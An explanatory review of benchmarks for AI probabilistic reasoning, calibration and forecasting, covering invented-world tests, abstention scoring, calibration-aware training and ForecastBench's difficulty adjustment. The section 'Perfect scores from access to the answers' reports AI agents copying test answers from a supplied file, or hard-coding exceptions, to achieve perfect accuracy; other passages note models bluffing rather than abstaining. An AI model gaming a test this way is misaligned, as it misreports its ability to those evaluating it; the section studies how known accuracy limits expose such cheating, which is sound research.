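| Covert transfer | Did the AI worker leak the tag? | Exact tag (the memo gives a range of up to four letters) | 7.4% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Credit risk | Will the firm default within a year? | Cash buffer | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

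The two leading models were also among the most expensive. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in every world. Dai and colleagues also identified the models in each world for which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate. Decision models took 10 of the 14 such places across the three worlds. The researchers do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, so a narrow lead may not hold up on new cases.

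The scores also depend on how the researchers capped extreme probabilities. To avoid infinite penalties, they treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. This changed over a quarter of DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers, and a looser cap could have made its score much worse.

More examples did not always help the two models that Dai and colleagues tested, a decision model called Jev and a generative model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each was given between 0 and 50 examples. Both improved with more examples in the credit-risk world. In peer review, Jev improved, with its KL divergence falling from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but Luna got worse, rising from 0.199 to 0.411. In covert transfer, Jev's score hardly changed and Luna did best with no examples.

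Dai and colleagues' figures for the peer review world imply that a forecaster who ignored the memos and always reported the 24.1% acceptance rate would have a KL divergence of about 0.36 nats. Luna did better than this with no examples but worse with 50. It may have overfitted to chance patterns, since each example gives only one outcome and some outcomes are flukes. The effect of extra examples on Luna also varied a good deal between the three repetitions.

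### Perfect scores from access to the answers

Because the Bayes error is known, evaluators can tell when a score is implausibly good. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent studied 50 examples and wrote a program to predict the outcomes of 500 test cases. Some agents also had a file containing the test answers and an instruction to maximize accuracy on the test.

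Agents with the answer file could achieve perfect accuracy, which is higher than any method could average without the file. In one credit-risk trial, the program looked up each memo in the file and copied the outcome. It got all 500 cases right, while the best possible predictor would get 97.5% right on average.

The researchers then scored the same predictions against the true probabilities. If a firm had a 20% chance of default and did default, a prediction of "default" earned 0.2, not 1. The copied answers had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the 97.5% limit, because copying an unlikely outcome is a bad prediction even when it matches the record.

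Removing the answer file lowered this program's accuracy to 83.8%, which showed that it relied on the file. The same check would have missed a program from a covert-transfer trial, in which an agent found the correct rule and then added 11 exceptions for cases where an innocent identifier happened to contain the tag. That program also had perfect accuracy, and it made exactly the same predictions without the file. In another trial, an agent that never saw the answers found the rule from its 50 examples and got 97.8% of the cases right.

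The experiment shows that a known limit on accuracy can expose cheating that an ordinary test would record as excellent performance. It does not show how often agents would cheat on their own initiative, since the instructions pointed them to the answers.

### Familiar problems and disguised ones

A model may also do well because it recognizes a problem from its training text. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) looked for this using 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems in which intuition tends to give the wrong answer. They reworded the well-known problems in the second set to make them harder to recognize. They tested models from eight companies, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

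The average score was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. The best model on the counterintuitive problems, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning turned on, scored 0.84. Reasoning helped most models on these problems, so the 0.59 average understates what the stronger versions could do. The set is small and the researchers chose its problems to mislead, so the average does not measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

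Comparing famous puzzles with disguised versions of the same puzzles gives more direct evidence. The models were almost perfect on most of the originals, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the story changed. Some of the stronger models recognized the disguised puzzles, which would have reduced the gap. But an unfamiliar story may also be harder to follow, which would have increased it.

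One puzzle reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it. The contestant should then switch, because the car is behind the remaining door two times in three.

In the new version, two sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth a fortune. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart and opens a door that hides one of them, choosing at random if both are available. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. Imagine 300 such games, with each prize behind the contestant's first door in 100 of them:

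- If the first door hides the valuable sheep, the host always shows the ordinary one. This gives 100 games that fit what the contestant saw.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host has to show the valuable one. None of these games fit.
- If it hides the car, the host shows the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives 50 games.

The contestant's first door hides the valuable sheep in 100 of the 150 games that fit the evidence, so the contestant should keep it. Several models instead chose to switch, which is the well-known answer to the standard Monty Hall problem.

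Avena and colleagues also added misleading advice to the problems. An incorrect answer from the user lowered the models' scores by 11% on average, and the same answer with a flawed argument lowered them by 7%. Scores fell by 34% when the wrong answer and explanation came from another model. The researchers suggest that models are especially easily swayed by each other's arguments, but the wrong answers also differed, and some may have been mistakes the models were already likely to make. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly protect against the misleading advice. The models' susceptibility to such advice is a concern for anyone who plans to have one AI system check another's estimates.

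### Stated probabilities and generated text

A model can state a probability correctly and then fail to use it. Mondal and colleagues tested this by looking at how models write. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities determine what it writes.

In one example, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B some figures on the mental health of hospital workers, of whom 18% work in surgical wards:

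| Condition | Surgical wards | Other wards | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

The model had to calculate the last column, which it did not see. On a multiple-choice question about the probability that a worker called Sam had anxiety, it put 99.96% of its probability on the correct option, 11%. When it then had to complete a sentence about which condition Sam was most likely to have, it put 99.08% on anxiety, although burnout is more likely. It then calculated the correct figures for both conditions but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

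The multiple-choice question requires one calculation, while the sentence requires three calculations and a comparison. The model also had no room to show its working in the sentence before naming a condition. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a harder task rather than a failure to use knowledge the model already had.

Simpler cases are more convincing. When the text described a single roll of a fair die, Llama-3.3-70B gave the six numbers nearly equal probabilities. Adding an earlier roll to the text distorted the probabilities for the next roll, even though one roll has no effect on another. When the text described two options labeled A and B as equally likely, all ten models in the study favored A, giving it probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99.

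Mondal and colleagues found similar problems across about 1,300 scenarios. They tested only open models, whose token probabilities researchers can inspect. The results suggest that a model may score well on stated probabilities but not take them into account when it drafts a report or chooses an action.

### Words such as "probably" and "might"

People often express uncertainty in words, and some conclusions follow from the words alone. If Maria will probably be at the party, then she might be there. But if Maria and Tom will each probably come, it does not follow that they will probably both come. If each has an independent 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36%.

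*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions of this type. The questions varied in names, activities and phrasing, none of which should affect the answer.

Many models strongly tended to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Average accuracy can hide this, because a model that always answers "yes" is right on every question whose answer is "yes". The researchers therefore calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no", and used the lower figure as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and random guessing scores about 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

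Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between negative questions with the same logical meaning, such as those that use "incorrect" and those that use "not correct". Some of this difference may not reflect bad reasoning. As Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, "Is it not correct that she will come?" often invites the answer "yes" in everyday English. The count of 9 in 29 is not a good guide to the strongest systems, because most of the models were open and only a few were leading commercial ones.

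The paper also treats a faulty rule as valid. As the paper states it, if A probably leads to B, then B is at least as likely as A. Suppose Anna comes to 60 of 100 parties, and Ben comes to 40 of those 60 and no others. If Anna comes, Ben probably does too, but he is less likely to come than Anna. One faulty rule among 13 could not explain the overall results, but it shows that a logically "known" answer can be wrong if the researchers make a mistake in their reasoning.

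### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

In all the tests so far, the model receives evidence and draws a conclusion from it. An agent working on its own must also decide what evidence to look for, and it can be good at one of these skills but bad at the other. Suppose a machine has one of two equally likely faults, and an agent can run a test that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. If it runs the weaker test and reports 60% confidence in the result, it has drawn the correct conclusion from that evidence, but it could have been 90% confident if it had chosen the better test.

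*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) separately measures how well people and a wide range of language models choose evidence and how well they draw conclusions from it. It compares them with the best possible strategy for each skill. Longer reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence. It also made the models accumulate evidence more like people do.

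If this pattern holds outside the experiment, a test that supplies all the evidence could overstate how much a new reasoning model has improved as an agent. The model might be much better than its predecessor at interpreting laboratory results but only slightly better at choosing which experiment to run.

### Learning from invented worlds

Researchers can also use invented worlds to train models. Bayesian teaching, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the program recommended flights and had to infer what a traveler wanted over several rounds of conversation. The language model learned to give the same recommendation as the program in each round.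 The training also helped with other recommendation tasks with a similar structure.

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to a much wider range of situations. A language model writes a short scenario about sport, healthcare or another subject, then writes a program that describes how the facts in the scenario could have arisen. Running the program gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as how strong a player is. The researchers used more than 10,000 of these scenarios to train two small open models. These models learned from the probabilities of all the possible answers, whereas those in the flight experiment learned only from a single recommended answer.

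The trained models made smaller errors on new scenarios, including ones with patterns of evidence that were missing from the training set. Their estimates about sport moved closer to people's. The models also did better on tests that other researchers had designed, including OPENESTIMATE, which uses real statistics, and six sets of multiple-choice questions. This suggests that they learned something more general than how to answer one kind of artificial question.

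The comparison with stronger models is harder to interpret. On the invented scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made larger errors than Llama-3-8B, a far smaller and older model, did before its extra training. This might be a real weakness in Gemini, but the "right" answers come from programs that another language model wrote, and those programs assume things the scenario leaves open, such as how much players' strengths vary. A model that made different but equally reasonable assumptions would appear wrong.

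ProbabilityBench has a similar limitation. In its credit-risk world, 21.1% of firms default within a year because Dai and colleagues chose numbers that produce this rate. A model that relied on the default rate among real firms could lose marks, even though knowing that rate would be useful to a bank.

The memos also state outright that a firm has strong cash flow or limited access to new loans, which a real analyst would have to judge from the firm's accounts. The rule already accounts for anything the memos leave out, but a real firm may fail because of a fraud that nobody suspected or a law that did not exist when the past cases occurred. A model can therefore reach a KL divergence of zero in an invented world without having to consider whether its list of possible causes is complete or whether the old pattern still applies.

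The memos are hard to make more realistic because any extra hint in the wording would change the right probability. Dai and colleagues would like to replace their fixed phrases with more natural prose written by a language model, but they would first need a way to ensure that the new text adds no clues and loses no facts.

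## Tests of whether a model's confidence fits what it knows

The capital of Australia is a settled fact, so the only uncertainty in a question about it is the model's own, and there is no right probability like those Dai and colleagues calculated for their invented worlds. Testers have to collect a model's confidence on many such questions and check whether its high-confidence answers are right more often than its low-confidence ones. The method they choose for obtaining the confidence has a large effect on the result.

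### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A tester who can see the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens can treat them as its confidence. But they measure how likely the model is to write particular words. A model with no doubt that the answer is New York City might split its probability between "New York" and "NYC" and so look unsure. One way around this is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words:

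Confidence = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False))

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) don't use token probabilities, partly because developers of the leading reasoning models mostly keep them private. They add that a reasoning model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first, so the probabilities before that reasoning may be a poor guide to the answer.

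A tester can ask any model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes these percentages as simple, easy to interpret and correlated with answer quality, but still overconfident. The same model produces both the answer and the percentage, so if it misses a mistake in the answer, it has no basis for lowering the percentage.

A tester can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This takes far more computation, and a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it every time and appear certain. When Matta and colleagues rephrased questions, the confidence they measured this way changed by 16 percentage points on average.

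Matta and colleagues applied all three methods to one Qwen model and 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, the test of short factual answers:

| Method | Root-mean-square calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

This model's stated percentages barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but the agreement among its answers did so fairly well. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless the testers measured confidence the same way for both.

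When the answer is a quantity, such as an average salary, the tester can ask for a distribution of possible values. This gives the most information, but the model has to describe the distribution correctly. Renda and colleagues let models choose among three standard shapes. One of these, the log-normal, takes its parameters as logarithms, and the instructions warn that entering 30 for 30 dollars gives an estimate of ten trillion dollars. Such an error would look like extreme ignorance of the subject.

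### What a model's background knowledge is worth

Renda and colleagues' OPENESTIMATE test contains 43 statistics about pay, 61 about company finance and 74 about health. Some describe everyone in a dataset, and others describe a group that meets up to three randomly chosen conditions. The researchers kept a condition only if it moved the average by at least 5%. According to the abstract, six models' estimates were about as informative as five samples from the data.

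To illustrate this equivalence with made-up numbers, suppose that weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average weight of five randomly chosen members will typically miss the group's true average by about 7 kg, and the average of 30 members by about 3 kg. If a model's estimates also miss by 7 kg on average, its background knowledge is as informative as a random sample of five people.

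For each statistic, Renda and colleagues drew five records from the relevant group and combined them with a prior that favored no value in particular. They measured how far the resulting estimate fell from the true figure, averaged this error over many possible draws, and divided the model's error by it:

Error ratio = model's average error ÷ average error of five-record estimates

A ratio of 1 means the model did as well as five records. Most models were no better than this, and some were significantly worse.

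Five is a rough average over very different subjects. The researchers also counted how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from a sample:

| Records in the sample | Pay | Company finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

On this measure, o4-mini's knowledge of health was equivalent to between 10 and 20 records, and its knowledge of pay to fewer than five. The company figures hardly change with sample size. This may be because a few huge firms dominate the averages, so that even 30 records usually give a bad estimate. The equivalence depends on how much the records vary as well as on what the model knows.

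Poor estimates were still useful when combined with data. Five pay records combined with o4-mini's distribution did better than the same five records alone in 71% of cases. For health, the advantage was gone once the sample reached 30 records.

Renda and colleagues scored the distributions themselves with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities. It treats every possible value as a yes-or-no question (is the true figure below this?), squares the error in the model's probability for each, and adds up the results. By this score, o4-mini was about as good as the five-record estimates for company finance, slightly worse for health and 2.4 times worse for pay.

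Ideally, a model would give wider distributions when its estimates are worse. The models tended to do this in health, but in pay and company finance their uncertainty was not a reliable guide to their errors. For pay, their distributions were, if anything, too wide, and their estimates were worse than those made from five records. For company finance, they were more confident than the five-record estimates and less accurate. They tended to guess too high in every subject.

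Renda and colleagues do not establish why confidence and accuracy were so weakly related. The strength of the relationship varied more between subjects than between models, which suggests it depends on the material a model has learned from. Published health research, for example, often reports how a figure differs between groups, and this might help a model recognize the limits of its knowledge. The way a model is asked seems to matter less, since changing the instructions, the amount of reasoning or the format of the distribution made little difference.

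All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left the smallest out of their main comparison because it misread the units. The test has no published results for the stronger models of 2026, so it is not yet clear whether they have improved.

### Confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Each model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage, and the organizers report accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error. When they first published the exam, the models they tested got under 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points.

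Accuracy has risen a great deal since then. In August 2025, the leading model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 50. In February 2026, according to the reference article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50, compared with 34% and 46 for Claude Opus 4.6. By autumn 2026, the leader on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the same test had an accuracy of 55% and a calibration error of 39.

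The fall in calibration error from 50 to 39 is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of 65 at 25% accuracy and 35 at 55% accuracy, a fall of 30 points with no change in its confidence.

Comparing models with the same accuracy avoids this problem. In autumn 2026, the second- and third-ranked models both answered about 46% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second model's average confidence was at most 67%. The third model would get an error of 51 if it claimed 97% confidence every time. At least one strong model of 2026 was therefore much less overconfident than its rivals, though still far from calibrated.

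The exam probably makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Its organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, which favors questions that models tend to get confidently wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to the reference article. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct one counts as overconfident.

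### Tests that reward abstention

Other tests check whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, rather than asking it for a percentage. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched one called AA-Omniscience. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, so a model benefits from answering only when it is more than 50% confident. Total scores range from −100 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only 4 of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13.

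Scores rose quickly in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in the September edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Much of the rise came from models knowing more, and some very knowledgeable models still guessed at most of what they did not know. In a spring edition of *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, or 86% of those it did not get right.

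In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier scores are not comparable with those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The published figures for two of the leading models imply roughly these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

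Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at declining the questions it would have got wrong. Which model is the better choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable would score higher if the penalty were less than about half a point. With a penalty of 9 points, Carbon's score would still be positive and Fable's would be far below zero. This calculation applies only to the answers the two models gave, because a model might answer differently if told that the penalty was so high.

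Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The rate is misleading on its own. In the September edition, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost everything.

### Do accuracy-only benchmarks keep models guessing?

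Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models bluff partly because developers and public rankings compare them by accuracy, which rewards guessing. In their view, adding a few specialized hallucination tests will not help much while dozens of prominent benchmarks still reward guessing, so they would rather change the scoring of those benchmarks.

The incentive is clearly real, but it is harder to show how much of the problem it causes. Gemini 4 Carbon was developed while accuracy-only benchmarks were still common, yet it gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right. A developer can evidently produce a cautious model before the rankings change. The company may have had commercial reasons, since customers in law or medicine might prefer such a model.

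The penalty for a wrong answer also has to suit the use. A wrong guess in a quiz does no harm, and a programmer who can test code immediately may want the model's best attempt even at 20% confidence, but an invented drug dose could harm a patient. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in the question partly solves this problem, because one benchmark could then cover several situations. That works only if models take the stated penalty into account, and the small models that Moon tested did not.

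Changing the benchmarks would also leave training unchanged. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers, and if that reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, training still encourages guessing.

### How post-training affects calibration

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models that had only been pretrained were fairly good at predicting which questions they could answer. This is less surprising because pretraining penalizes a model by the log loss of its next-token probabilities. Log loss is a proper score, so the model does best when those probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

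Post-training has no such guarantee. According to Matta and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found worse calibration after training on human preferences. Raters may well prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one.

Later results are less uniform. In the comparison of two Llama models described earlier, training on human preferences slightly reduced the calibration error, but the model's confidence no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

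Lee and Lee studied the newer kind of post-training, which rewards a model only for reaching the correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. On similar problems, its accuracy rose from 41% to 57% and its expected calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.40. These figures fit a model that claimed about 95% confidence before training and 97% after, and whose error fell because it got more answers right, not because it judged its abilities more realistically. Its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.45, which is slightly worse than chance.

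On unfamiliar tasks, such as general-knowledge questions, this model's calibration error hardly changed, while a small Llama model's rose from 0.44 to 0.53. On mathematics, the Llama model's error fell from 0.63 to 0.35, so a developer who tested only on mathematics might have concluded that the training had made the model more trustworthy.

### Rewarding calibration in training

If the reward causes the problem, a developer can change the reward. RLCR, a method that Lee and Lee credit to Damani and colleagues, gives the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is

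p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The average score is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals its probability p of being right. A model that is right half the time and says so scores 0.25 on average, while one that is right 90% of the time and says so scores 0.81. Because the score rewards accuracy as well as honest confidence, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving wrong answers and correctly reporting low confidence in them.

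Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses points for any gap between its two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it loses points for having trusted its reasoning. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions, three requiring complex reasoning and three testing factual knowledge:

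| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC halved the untrained model's calibration error without reducing its accuracy. Lee and Lee also tried a separate program that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It worked well on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.83, but its AUROC on the unfamiliar questions was only 0.57.

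Part of RL-ARC's advantage may come from a general push toward lower confidence. Its reward is no longer strictly proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in its reasoning. Understating confidence in this way reduces the calibration error of an initially overconfident model, even if the model gets no better at spotting its mistakes. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both.

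The experiments show that the reward affects calibration and that some of the benefit carries over to new subjects. But the models tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so the results do not measure how much a leading model would gain.

### Should models match human judgments?

Many everyday questions have neither a known probability nor a settled answer, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. Kamath and colleagues made 210 items of this kind from 105 questions in COPA, an older test of commonsense reasoning. Each of these questions describes a situation and two possible effects, and the researchers turned each effect into a separate item. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100. The researchers then put the same items to eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini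 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 times each.

The models broadly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. But when people's typical rating was near the middle of the scale, the models tended to choose a high or low number. The models' 30 answers to an item also almost always varied less than the ratings from different people.

When a new group of people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original group's and the spread was similar, so the human ratings were not just noise. Kamath and colleagues tried to make the models' answers more varied by raising the randomness setting and by having the models adopt different personas, but neither made the answers vary as much as people's did. Pooling the answers of all eight models came closer to the human pattern but did not match it. More reasoning did not significantly change a model's typical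 rating.

The difference in spread may not be a fault in the models, because the human ratings came from different people with different experiences of traffic, while each set of 30 model answers came from a single model. One person answering the same question 30 times might also vary very little, but the experiment did not test this. Someone who wants advice would usually prefer a model that gives the same answer each time. The lack of variety is a problem for a researcher using a model in place of a survey, because the simulated public would disagree far less than the real one.

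The models' avoidance of middling ratings is more worrying, and Kamath and colleagues take it as a sign of overconfidence. But a rating is overconfident only if events turn out differently more often than it implies, and these items have no outcomes. People also make systematic errors with probabilities, as Feufel and colleagues' medical students did, and a rating of 50 may sometimes mean "I have no idea". Human judgments are the right standard for a model meant to predict what people will think, but researchers would need traffic records to find out whether people or models estimate highway accidents more accurately.

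## How live forecasting tests are built

In a live forecasting test, researchers record each forecaster's probabilities for events that have not happened yet, then score them once the outcomes are known. For example, researchers could find out whether people or models estimate accidents better by collecting their estimates now and counting the accidents later.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about future events because tests with a fixed list of past events go out of date. A question about 2023 was a fair test of a model whose training text ended in 2022, but a newer model's training text may contain the answer.

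The main drawback of live tests is the wait for outcomes. In July 2024, the organizers of ForecastBench gave 90 questions from prediction platforms to a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Dominus (2026) analyzed the benchmark's public code and data in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and found that only 57 of the questions had an outcome two years later.

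The scores are also noisy. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% to every event, its Brier score is 0.04 each time the event happens and 0.64 each time it doesn't. Its average over 250 independent questions will typically differ from the expected 0.16 by about 0.015. That is nearly as large as the 0.02 gap that Bastani and colleagues reported between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025. Forecasters who answer the same questions share much of this luck, so comparisons between them are more reliable.

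Many questions depend on the same events, which adds to the noise. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025 who considers the presidential election a toss-up. If the forecaster answers every question as though one candidate were certain to win, it has an even chance of an excellent score, and so a much better chance of topping the ranking than one that reports honest probabilities. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it only ensures that honest probabilities earn the best score on average.

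### One round of ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a new round of ForecastBench every two weeks. For the round of 28 September 2025, software assembled 500 yes-or-no questions about ten days before the deadline. It made 250 of them by filling in templates with data on armed conflict, economics, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley on 28 October. The other 250 came from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on or predict events. One of these asked whether the United States would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

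The two halves test somewhat different skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that language models may have an advantage on data questions, which reward looking up figures and working out how often something happens. Platform questions, which the institute calls market questions, often require judgment about one-off events.

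The institute prepares the questions early to leave time for surveys of human forecasters. AI teams receive them only 24 hours before the deadline, so they have little time to game the test. For a data question, the prompt includes the latest value of the series, and forecasters may have to give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. For a market question, the prompt on the main leaderboard includes the market price from the day the software assembled the questions. That price is usually ten days old by the deadline.

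The main leaderboard, the tournament board, accepts any scaffold, including web search and combinations of models. A separate baseline board tests models with standard prompts, without tools and without showing them the market price. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board, which would make it harder to separate progress in the models from progress in their scaffolds.

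After the deadline, software checks the sources every night and scores the questions that have resolved, meaning their outcomes are available. A system can appear on a preliminary board once 225 of its data questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. It must wait 50 days to appear on the tournament board, so a system that first entered on 28 September could appear there on 17 November. According to Dominus's account of the institute's methodology paper, rankings on market questions don't get much more stable after about 50 days, when roughly 70% of the top quarter stay in it.

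The overall score weights market questions and data questions equally, however many of each have resolved. The superforecasters' 57 market questions therefore count as much in total as their 521 data questions.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Today's AI systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in July 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stresses that any comparison between the AI systems and the superforecasters is therefore an extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same caveat. The organizers adjust every score for question difficulty, because a system that happened to get easy questions would otherwise look better than it is.

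For data questions, forecasters who took part in several rounds serve as a link between those rounds. Suppose model A has a Brier score of 0.10 in the first round and model C has 0.15 in the second. Model B scored 0.12 in the first and 0.18 in the second. If B's ability did not change, the second round was harder by 0.06. C's score is then equivalent to 0.09 in the first round, slightly better than A's. The full method, a two-way fixed effects model, makes such comparisons across all forecasters and questions at once.

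Links of this kind become less reliable over time because a model's knowledge goes out of date, which can make later questions look harder than they are. The institute therefore drops a model from the calculation more than a year after its training cutoff.

For market questions on the tournament board, the market's own squared error serves as the measure of difficulty. If q is again the forecaster's probability, y the outcome (1 or 0) and m the market price at the deadline, then

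Adjusted score = (q − y)² − (m − y)²

A forecaster who matches the market scores zero, and a negative score is better than the market's. Here are two forecasts of events that both happened:

| Market price | Forecast | Forecaster's squared error | Market's squared error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

The second forecast has the worse Brier score but the better adjusted score, because the market was even further from the truth. Forecasters still do best on average by reporting what they believe, since they cannot change the market's error.

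Bastani and colleagues outline this rule, and Dominus found it in the benchmark's code. The baseline board differs by using the linking method for market questions as well. The institute told Dominus that the price at the deadline is a suitable standard for tournament entrants because they have tools and scaffolds.

According to Dominus, the institute's methodology paper reports a test of the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability was known. The adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

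The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's gap with the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that when the market's squared error was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Luck may explain part of this. A market price of 5% has a squared error of 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.90 if it does, so the same question can count as very easy or very hard. Forecasters with less extreme probabilities lose less when there is an upset, so in principle a forecaster could benefit from a set of questions with many upsets. But when Dominus corrected for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their score changed by less than 0.001.

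The published board converts the results to a scale called the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced because Brier scores are hard to explain. For market questions,

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average market error))

The index converts a perfect Brier score to 100 and a score of 0.25, the result of always forecasting 50%, to 50. In August 2026 the average market error was 0.077, so a forecaster who matched the market at the deadline would have scored about 72. This average moves as more questions resolve, so a forecaster's index can change without any change in their forecasts.

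The shown price is slightly less accurate than the price at the deadline because it is older. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who repeated the shown price would have scored about 71. The organizers' own models had a median score of 68 when they saw the price and 52 when they did not. Most of their apparent skill on market questions therefore came from seeing the price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. Some models nearly copy the price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 gave the exact shown price on 26 of 122 questions, and that the median gap between its forecasts and the shown prices was half a percentage point.

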